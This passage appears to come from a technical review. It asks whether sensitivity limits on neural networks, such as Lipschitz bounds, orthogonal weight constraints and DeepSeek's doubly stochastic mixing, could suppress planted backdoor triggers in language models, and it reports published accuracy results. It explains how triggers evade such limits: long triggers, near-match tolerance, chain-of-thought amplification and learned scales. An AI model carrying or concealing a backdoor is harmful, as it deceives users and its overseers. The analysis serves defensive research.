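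This measure differs from the required slope. With one token per bit, flipping a bit replaces one token, so switching from 99 percent confidence in one answer to 99 percent confidence in the other requires an *L* of at least 4.6, whether the task is to compute parity or report the first bit. Parity requires this switch at every position, but the switch is no steeper, so an end-to-end bound doesn't become harder to satisfy as the string gets longer.

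Limits on the layers are more of a problem. For a transformer that computes a function *f* on *n* bits, Hahn and Rofin proved that

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[B(x)^2\big]\ge\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{H}{n}$$

Here as_n(*f*) is the average sensitivity and *H* is the number of heads per layer. *C* depends on the norms of the weights and embeddings, and *B* is the product of the normalization layers' largest gains, which are high when a vector's entries differ little. For parity, the main term on the right grows from 4.7 at 100 bits to 33 at 10,000, so either the weights or the normalization gains must grow too. Capping both therefore rules out computing parity in a single pass beyond some length. Computing the majority or the first bit does not require such growth on average.

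### Steepness in the weights

Hahn and Rofin's main theorem is that, on long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer with outputs of 1 and −1 causes an average squared error of at least as_n(*f*)/*n*, minus a term that shrinks quickly with the model's width. For parity this bound is close to 1, the error of a model that always outputs 0, while for majority and the first bit it approaches 0. Learning parity on long strings therefore requires training to reach a very narrow minimum of the loss.

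They tested this with small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. They trained each from ten random starts and discarded runs that failed to fit the function. For parity, the damage from random noise in the weights rose steadily with string length. It was orders of magnitude smaller and barely increased for majority, the first bit and the mean. During training on 25-bit parity, the steepness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

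A function's steepness in its weights can differ from its steepness in its input. For the function *f* = *wx*, the slope with respect to the input is *w* and the slope with respect to the weight is *x*. With *w* = 1,000 and *x* = 0.001, the function is very sensitive to its input and hardly sensitive to its weight, and swapping the two numbers reverses this. The two are related in deep networks because, as Newhouse and colleagues point out, the effect of an early layer's weights on the output depends on the gain of the layers after it. A limit on gain can thus flatten the valley that parity requires, but the theorem does not establish how tight the limit would have to be. The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length and transformers without causal masking.

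In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on some of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labeled by random functions, and had them predict the labels for the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, so transformers already tend to learn functions that depend on few bits at a time, even without an added constraint.

That preference does not protect against triggers. For example, a behavior might appear only when ten chosen bits are all 1. Flipping one bit can then change the output only if at least nine of the ten are already 1, so the average sensitivity is 20/1,024, or about 0.02. The average covers all inputs, so it is almost zero for any behavior that few inputs trigger.

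### Writing out the steps

A model can avoid the hard version of parity by writing out the parity after each bit. For the string 1011, these running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each depends only on the previous parity and the next bit, so its sensitivity is 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step also has a fixed limit for any other process that moves between a finite number of states. In their experiments, a transformer that wrote out the running parities stayed in a flat region of the loss even for strings of about 300 bits.

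In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that an idealized transformer, in which each head attends to exactly one token, needs a number of written steps for parity that grows in proportion to the input length. The proof fixes a fraction of the input bits so that they take up every head's attention, and a short chain then leaves other bits with no effect on the answer. Multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether two points in a network are connected also need chains that grow at least in proportion to the input length.

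Ordinary transformers learned parity on strings of up to 500 bits when they wrote only every *k*th running parity, for *k* up to about 3. Filler dots in place of the running parities helped much less, even when there were more dots than bits, so the content of the intermediate steps matters as well as their number.

A sensitivity limit might therefore still allow much reasoning, but it would require longer answers, and a long chain needs reliable steps. If a model samples each of 500 steps with a 99 percent probability of choosing the right token, it gets them all right less than 1 percent of the time. To succeed 99 percent of the time, it needs a probability of about 99.998 percent per step, which raises the smallest *L* for a one-token change from 4.6 to 10.8. Always choosing the most likely token avoids this requirement, because the right token then only has to be slightly more likely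 than any other.

Choosing a token also undoes part of the constraint. Even if a token scores only slightly higher than the others, once chosen it becomes a definite symbol in the next step's input. A bound on each pass through the network therefore does not limit the sensitivity of the whole chain. A model could write out a faint sign of a trigger just as it writes out a running parity.

### When one token changes the whole answer

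The path-star task looks like a natural test of this kind of sensitivity. A graph has several arms that start at the same node. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the start and end nodes of one arm, and must output that arm. In one example, the graph has 12 arms of five nodes each, and the path from node 29 to node 2 is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Changing the end node from 2 to the end of another arm changes every node in the answer after the first.

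Standard language models trained on this task choose the right arm no more often than chance. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) tests an earlier conjecture that they fail because the answer depends on a single token. If so, giving the model several nodes from the correct arm should help. It did on small graphs, but giving the model one randomly chosen node from that arm helped more, even though the answer still depended on one token. Frydenlund found little support for the conjecture but considers the test inconclusive because the extra nodes may also have added noise.

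Frydenlund attributes the failure to training that gives the model too much help. Training supplies the correct previous node at every step, so the model can learn to look up the next connection without planning. Only the first choice then teaches it to search. Hiding some of the previous nodes made small versions of the task learnable, as did training on branching trees or graphs of different sizes. The failure is therefore poor evidence that models can't learn a response to one decisive token.

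A limit on attention scores could still make the task harder. To find the first step in the example, a model can work backward from 2 to 59, then 6, then 12, which takes three lookups among 48 connections. With a score gap of 2 and one token per connection, each lookup gives the correct connection at most 14 percent of the attention weight. If the dilution compounds, about 0.25 percent of the signal is left after three lookups.

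### Remembering and forgetting

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same weights at each step. In *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017) tested how close to orthogonal the weight matrix of such a network should be by keeping all its singular values within a chosen margin of 1. Forcing them to equal 1 exactly, so that the matrix strictly preserved the size of signals, could slow learning and make the final model worse.

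A network that preserves every signal perfectly also keeps signals that are no longer useful. If an orthogonal network without a nonlinear function adds each new input to its memory, 10,000 irrelevant inputs in random directions add up to a vector about 100 times as long as any one of them. Jing, Gulcehre and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Orthogonal Recurrent Units*, found that orthogonal networks cannot forget. They added gates, which multiply parts of the memory by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. The gated network did better than both purely orthogonal and standard gated networks on several tests of long-term memory.

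A closed gate erases a direction, so the step is no longer near-isometric. A small change in a gate can also cause a large change in the output. If a gate multiplies a stored value of 100, moving the gate from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the output by 1. These experiments limited the memory's weight matrix rather than the whole network's response, but they suggest that useful networks need to shrink some signals.

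### Rare examples

Good accuracy also seems to depend on examples that occur only once or twice in the training data. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured how much a network's chance of labeling a training image correctly falls when that image is left out of training. If the network labels the image correctly 90 percent of the time when trained with it and 20 percent when trained without it, the image's memorization score is 0.7. Many images had high scores, and some of these each helped the network label one similar-looking test image. Removing memorized images from the training data lowered test accuracy.

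Language models have similar trouble with rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that models answer a factual question much more reliably when many training documents mention its subject together with the answer. Anything that further weakens learning from rare examples would probably do the most harm on questions about rare facts, which models already answer least reliably.

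Memorization doesn't require a steep response, since the 1-Lipschitz network learned random labels, but a slope penalty during training can still prevent it. Under the simple penalty worked out earlier, a network learns a response only if the share of examples that need it, times the distance involved, exceeds twice the penalty. For a patch at a distance of 2.6 in 1 percent of the images, learning stops at a penalty of 0.013. For one unusual image among 50,000, at a distance of 4.6 from other classes, it stops at 0.000046. The penalty needed to stop the network from learning the patch is therefore about 280 times the penalty needed to stop it from learning the unusual image, unless that image shares features with others.

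### Triggers compared with useful tasks

The table compares a trigger with three legitimate functions on strings of 101 bits, with one token per bit. As before, the smallest *L* is the minimum needed to switch from 99 percent confidence in one answer to 99 percent confidence in the other.

| Behavior | Average sensitivity | Input distance | Smallest *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
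| Majority, near a tie | 8.0 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| First bit | 1 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Ten chosen bits all 1 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The distance given for the trigger is its distance from a typical string, which matches it in five of the ten bits. Telling the trigger apart from a string with nine matches would take an *L* of 4.6, but an attacker doesn't need that precision, because such near matches are rare in ordinary input and a backdoor that sometimes responds to them is still useful to the attacker. A model that computes parity, however, must distinguish neighboring strings, and one that computes majority can avoid doing so only by being unsure when the count is close.

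Attention gives longer triggers a similar advantage. With a gap of 2, a single matching token among 1,000 gets 0.7 percent of the weight, while nine matching tokens, the length of the French trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced, together get 6.3 percent. A user who needs one account number from a long document can't spread it over nine tokens to get the same advantage.

A one-token trigger such as "cf", however, needs more slope than tasks such as identifying a text's topic, where many words point to the same answer. A tight limit could therefore remove such a trigger from a topic classifier without hurting its performance much, but it couldn't do the same for a model that also has to follow negation or look up single facts.

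## What constrained networks lose in accuracy

The measured loss of accuracy from a sensitivity limit depends mostly on what the limit covers. Proven bounds on an entire network have reduced accuracy a lot. Limits on single layers reduce it little and often improve language models slightly, but they constrain the network as a whole much less.

### Image classifiers

In 2017, Cisse and colleagues found almost no drop in accuracy. They trained 28-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 16-layer ones on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, each with and without their Parseval constraints. They then attacked the test images with a single step that raises the loss. In this table, the attack changes each image by about 1 percent of its length as a vector.

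| Data | Ordinary, clean | Parseval, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Parseval, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 96.3% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.7% | 80.7% | 44.6% | 55.4% |
| SVHN | 98.4% | 98.1% | 92.7% | 93.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the advantage shrank to 2 points when the attack was about twice as large. At that size, a version with orthogonal weights but ordinary residual sums scored 61.4 percent, below the unconstrained network's 67.2 percent. An ordinary network with adversarial training scored 84.9 percent. Single-step attacks are a weak test, because an attacker who takes many small steps usually finds more damaging changes.

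Near-isometry let more of the input's variety reach the later layers. Cisse and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and counted the directions needed to cover 99 percent of the variation in a layer's activations. In the fourth layer, an ordinary network needed 0.5 percent of the available directions, while a Parseval network needed 56 percent. The richer signal may help with classification, but it is also more likely to preserve a faint trigger.

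The constraint had little effect on accuracy, partly because the network could still enlarge its scores. Cisse and colleagues limited the hidden layers but trained the last layer with ordinary weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each step. Certified classifiers fix the scale of the whole network and train for wide margins, and they lose much more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 2025 network with block reflector layers was 14 points less accurate than the ordinary network in the table. The networks of Chiron and colleagues were 9 points less accurate with a limit of 32 and 33 points less accurate with a limit of 1. These constrained networks also differ from the ordinary ones in architecture, so the limit may not account for the whole gap.

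### A transformer with a proven bound

Newhouse and colleagues were apparently the first to train transformers with an end-to-end bound that holds throughout training. They removed layer normalization, query and key normalization, and a function that squashes the final scores. They divided the activation function, GELU, by its steepest slope, 1.1289. Their residual layers take a weighted average of the input and the branch's output, and their attention uses the bounded 1/*d* version. They divided the output of attention by 3, because a change in the input reaches it through the queries, the keys and the values. They kept the RMS size of every token's embedding at or below 1, and after each training step they limited the gain of all the other weight matrices.

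That last step depends on the training algorithm. Each Muon update has a known largest singular value, so the program can calculate how much shrinking offsets it in the worst case. With a learning rate η and a weight decay λ, a matrix of norm *w* has a norm of at most (1 − λη)*w* + η after one step. The two effects balance at *w* = 1/λ, so with a decay of 0.1, a norm that starts at or below 10 stays there. AdamW, a standard algorithm, offers no such guarantee. In 2,400 small training runs on CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare's text, Muon generally reached a lower loss than AdamW at the same bound.

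A tight bound did not visibly hurt performance on Shakespeare text. A three-layer model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted the next character correctly 60 percent of the time. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

Web text was much harder. Their main experiment used models with 145 million parameters and started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of GPT-2 as fast as possible. In the table, the cap is the largest gain allowed for a single weight matrix, and accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. Modula is an earlier design they built on.

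| Model | Cap | End-to-end bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| Modula baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 37.4% | 3.49 | 1,464 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.13 | 61 |
| Bounded, spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
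| Bounded, hard capping | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.81 | 71 |
| Bounded, soft capping | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| Bounded, spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.58 | 103 |
| Same design without a cap | none | none | 0.7 billion | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| Bounded, spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

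The speedrun baseline has a perplexity (*e* raised to the loss) of 27, which means its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 27 equally likely tokens. The model with a bound of 10 has a perplexity of about 156. Matching the baseline required a cap of 16 and four times as much text.

The weak selectivity of 1/*d* attention may explain part of the accuracy loss at the tightest bound, but Newhouse and colleagues did not test retrieval or reasoning. They also chose the caps and score scales by trial and error, so a better design might lose less accuracy.

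### How the bound reaches 10²⁶⁴

The calculation goes through the network twice. The first pass finds the largest size the activations could reach in each layer. The second adds and multiplies the constants of the network's parts, as in the review by Luo and colleagues, to bound how much a small change could grow.

Suppose a twelve-layer transformer has 24 blocks, half of them attention and half feed-forward, and each residual layer gives its block a weight of 1/24. If the bound so far is *L* and the next block has a constant of *B*, the new bound is

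$$L\left(\frac{23}{24}+\frac{B}{24}\right)$$

With a cap of 1, no block has a constant above 1 and the bound does not grow with depth. A feed-forward block contains two matrices, so with a cap of 16 its constant can reach 16 × 16/1.1289, or about 227. One block with that constant multiplies the bound by 10.4.

Attention adds far more, because its constant depends on the size of its inputs. Newhouse and colleagues proved that it is at most

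$$\max\big(1,\;\lVert v\rVert\max(\lVert q\rVert,\lVert k\rVert)\big)$$

where the norms are the largest RMS sizes of any value, query or key. If activations could grow tenfold in every layer, the product of two such sizes could grow a hundredfold. Over twelve layers, these products would multiply to 10¹³². The exponent of the bound therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth.

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ excludes nothing that a computer can represent, so the network could satisfy it with any response to any trigger. The bound would allow a change of 10⁻²⁶³ in an embedding to move the scores by 10, and the embeddings of two different tokens are always much further apart than that.

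The true sensitivity is probably much lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in this model exceeded 160, while the largest in the baseline was 148,480. But the batch was ordinary text with no trigger, so it does not show how the network would respond to one. Small activations also do not rule out steep responses, since a unit that outputs only 0 or 1 can still switch abruptly between them.

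Even the bound of 10 allows large changes in individual scores, because it limits only the RMS change over all the output scores. Replacing one token with an unrelated one moves its embedding by an RMS distance of about 1.4, so the scores can change by an RMS of 14. With roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the bound would still hold if a single score changed by about 3,000 and the rest stayed the same. The bound alone therefore does not rule out a one-token trigger. The distance measure does help a defender against longer triggers, because it uses the largest change at any position, so replacing ten tokens allows no larger a change in the scores than replacing one.

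### A small image network with a meaningful bound

Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, both with about 45 percent accuracy. One had a bound of 15.2, and the other, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had one of 7,618.8. They attacked 2,000 test images with increasingly large changes. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy, and its confidence in the correct class started lower but declined more slowly.

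These bounds also use RMS units. With 3,072 input values and ten scores, dividing the bounds by √307.2 gives ordinary Lipschitz bounds of 0.87 and 435. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the high-contrast patch needs an *L* of at least 1.3 to swing the network from 99 percent confidence in one class to 99 percent in another, so a bound of 0.87 rules this out. It also rules out such a swing between most ordinary images and their nearest neighbor of another class. The patch could still change the label of an image the network was unsure about.

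This comparison shows that training can lower the bound 500-fold without reducing accuracy. But both networks got more than half of the images wrong, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a good classifier would lose.

### Layer constraints in language models

The main experiments in recent work on layer constraints and residual mixing measure loss, stability and performance on standard benchmarks. They do not test planted triggers or other rare conditional behaviors. The results therefore bear on premise (d), that useful behaviors survive, but only for fairly common behaviors.

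A network can lose a rare ability with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and a constraint lowers the probability of the right token there from 90 to 1 percent. The loss on that token rises by ln 90, or 4.5, but the average over all tokens rises by only 0.00045. Most differences between training methods in these studies are larger than that.

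*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the largest singular value of each hidden weight matrix. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this constraint with fixing a matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether making a matrix's rows perpendicular helps when training already controls their lengths.

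| Constraint | Parameters | Training tokens | Measure | Muon without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value (Xie and colleagues) | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | Average benchmark accuracy | 55.3% | 56.4% |
| Largest singular value (An and colleagues) | 1.2 billion | 48 billion | Perplexity | 12.99 | 12.90 |
| Frobenius norm (An and colleagues) | 1.2 billion | 48 billion | Perplexity | 12.99 | 12.85 |
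| Row directions of length 1, learned row gains (Hu and colleagues) | 3.1 billion | 124 billion | Loss | 2.036 | 2.024 |
| Same, with perpendicular rows in blocks of 32 (Hu and colleagues) | 3.1 billion | 124 billion | Loss | 2.036 | 2.025 |

The optimizer of Xie and colleagues uses the update that lowers the loss fastest while leaving the largest singular value nearly unchanged, then rescales the matrix to correct the small remaining error. The other singular values can be anything below the largest. A model trained this way reached AdamW's final loss of 2.588 in 19 percent fewer steps, compared with 12 percent fewer for Muon, even though the learning rate had been tuned for AdamW. Each step took 11 percent longer than with Muon. A simpler version that only rescales the matrices took 1 percent longer and averaged 56.2 percent accuracy on the benchmarks.

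The improvement was uneven. Accuracy on a test of difficult science questions rose from 37.5 percent with Muon to 38.3 percent with the constraint. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use the earlier text of a passage to predict its last word, accuracy was 65.2 percent with Muon and 65.1 percent with the constraint. None of the benchmarks required finding one item in a long document.

An and colleagues repeated their comparison on models of 240 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters, each with 40 training tokens per parameter and five random starts. Both constraints slightly improved perplexity over Muon at every size. Storing the weights with fewer digits raised the final loss by about 1 for Muon but by less than 0.05 with either constraint.

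### The cost of full orthogonality

Hu and colleagues came closest to testing near-isometric weights in language models. A square matrix with perpendicular rows of fixed length has about half as many free parameters as an unconstrained one. They varied the strength of this constraint by dividing each matrix into blocks of *d* rows and requiring the rows to be perpendicular only within a block. With *d* = 1, the constraint fixes the length of each row's direction vector but not the angles between rows. The network also learns a gain for each row.

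For a model with 360 million parameters and 14.4 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.462 with *d* = 1, 2.463 with *d* = 8 and 2.467 with *d* = 32. Larger blocks were clearly worse. With manifold Muon, a training method designed for orthogonal matrices, the loss was 0.026 to 0.142 higher than with *d* = 1, depending on the block size. The largest increase, 0.142, raises perplexity by 15 percent. At 1.3 billion parameters, the increase in loss ranged from 0.023 to 0.063.

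These penalties are much smaller than the 1.77 that Newhouse and colleagues' tightest bound added to the loss. However, Hu and colleagues' matrices are not necessarily isometries, because the constraint keeps their rows perpendicular while training still sets each row's gain, or how strongly it responds. If two rows have learned gains of 3 and 0.2, the matrix's singular values are also 3 and 0.2.

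Networks may keep rows distinct without much help. In the trained models with *d* = 1, the average absolute cosine similarity between rows in the same group of 32 was 0.030, close to the 0.025 expected for random directions. After further training on commonsense questions, the 3.1-billion-parameter models with different block sizes had accuracies within 0.4 points of the *d* = 1 model.

Hu and colleagues also reexamined five earlier methods whose developers had credited their gains to orthogonality, and traced each gain to something else, such as controlling the lengths of rows. One method's advantage over AdamW shrank from 0.031 to 0.009 when both stored their numbers more precisely, and in a separate setup it reversed with longer training.

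### DeepSeek's constrained residual mixing

Another kind of constraint applies to the residual path. Hyper-connections split this path into several parallel streams. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams, processes it, writes the result back to all of them, and also mixes the streams directly:

$$x_{l+1}=H_l\,x_l+h_{\text{post}}^{T}\,F(h_{\text{pre}}\,x_l)$$

Here *F* is an attention or feed-forward block, and *H* is the mixing matrix. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained such a model with 27 billion parameters and four streams. Without a constraint on *H*, the product of the mixing matrices could amplify a signal almost 3,000-fold, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 steps.

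They therefore required *H* to be doubly stochastic, which means that its entries are never negative and every row and column adds to 1. With two streams, for example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) leaves (1, 1) unchanged and turns (1, −1) into (0.8, −0.8). It preserves the average of the streams and shrinks the difference between them. No doubly stochastic matrix can increase the length of a signal, and the product of two such matrices is also doubly stochastic.

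To compute *H*, the model makes every entry positive with an exponential function, then alternately rescales the columns and rows to make each one add up to 1. DeepSeek's program stops after 20 rounds, so the result is approximate. The largest gain of the combined mixing matrices, measured by their row and column sums, was about 1.6 instead of 1. The four-stream design added 6.7 percent to training time.

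| Benchmark | Ordinary residual path | Unconstrained mixing | Doubly stochastic mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied reasoning problems | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| DROP, reasoning about a text | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary model came with the extra streams, since the unconstrained version had it too. The constraint made training stable and raised most scores a little further. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Li, Sha and Yang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 also uses this method.

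### When the streams stop mixing

A constraint may barely reduce accuracy because the model hardly uses the part that it limits. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) examined the learned mixing matrices in a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters, using DeepSeek's method and two variants that make the matrices exactly doubly stochastic. In all three, the largest entry in each row had a median between 0.90 and 1 and was nearly always on the diagonal. The matrices were therefore close to the identity, and each stream passed through almost unchanged.

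Their explanation is that doubly stochastic mixing tends to erase the differences between streams, so the model avoids mixing. Li and colleagues calculated how fast the differences fade. With *n* streams, each layer multiplies their size by at most

$$1-n\,\min_{ij}H_{ij}$$

With four streams and a smallest entry of 0.02, this factor is 0.92, so at most 8 percent of the original difference remains after 30 layers. Only permutation matrices, which reorder the streams without blending them, avoid this loss completely.

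The average of the streams passes along the residual path with a gain of exactly 1, whether it carries a useful feature or a trigger's signal.

It is less clear whether the matrices in DeepSeek's larger models collapse toward the identity. Li and colleagues note that the single-layer matrices published for the 27-billion-parameter model have many entries between 0.05 and 0.5, and that products over 30 or more layers are almost uniform. The streams in that model mix, and their differences fade as the theory predicts. The two models differ in size and training, and either difference could explain the contrast.

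Liu and colleagues propose allowing negative entries while keeping the row and column sums at 1 and the largest singular value at 1. For three streams, one such matrix is

$$H=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&2\\2&2&-1\\-1&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

An orthogonal mixing matrix blends the streams but preserves every length, including the lengths of the differences between them, so it cannot shrink the trace of a trigger. Some designs use such matrices, but the method of Liu and colleagues can also shrink chosen differences. They report better benchmark results than with the doubly stochastic versions, and training remained stable.

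### How the rest of the network restores gain

DeepSeek's gain of about 1.6 applies only to the path that bypasses the attention and feed-forward blocks. The weights for reading from the four streams can each be almost 1, and those for writing back can each be almost 2, so the two weight vectors can have lengths of almost 2 and 4. Even a block with a gain of 1 could therefore add a response almost eight times as large as its input, and the method does not limit the block's own gain to 1.

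Learned scales can also offset a limit on the weights. In An and colleagues' models, the normalization layers multiply each entry of a vector by a learned number. When the researchers loosened the limit, the network learned smaller multipliers. At 600 million parameters, perplexity stayed between 15.28 and 15.33 under both constraints as the limit rose fivefold. A limit that the network can offset this easily is unlikely to remove a trigger.

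In attention, a learned factor can remove the benefit of an orthogonal one. Hu and colleagues tried writing the query and key matrices as *SQ*, where *Q* has blocks of perpendicular rows and *S* can mix and amplify the rows within each block. With the largest version, a few heads in the 3.1-billion-parameter model reached attention scores of 300 to 5,000, while the scores in the *d* = 1 model never exceeded 222.

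The permitted gains also multiply with depth. Xie and colleagues' spectral-sphere method worked best when each matrix could about double the RMS size of its input. Two such matrices in a row can have a gain of 4, and a residual layer adds their output to its input, which raises the possible gain to 5. The 1.7-billion-parameter model has 28 attention blocks and 28 feed-forward blocks, so the weight limits alone would allow a total gain of 5⁵⁶, or about 10³⁹. This estimate leaves out the gains from normalization and attention.
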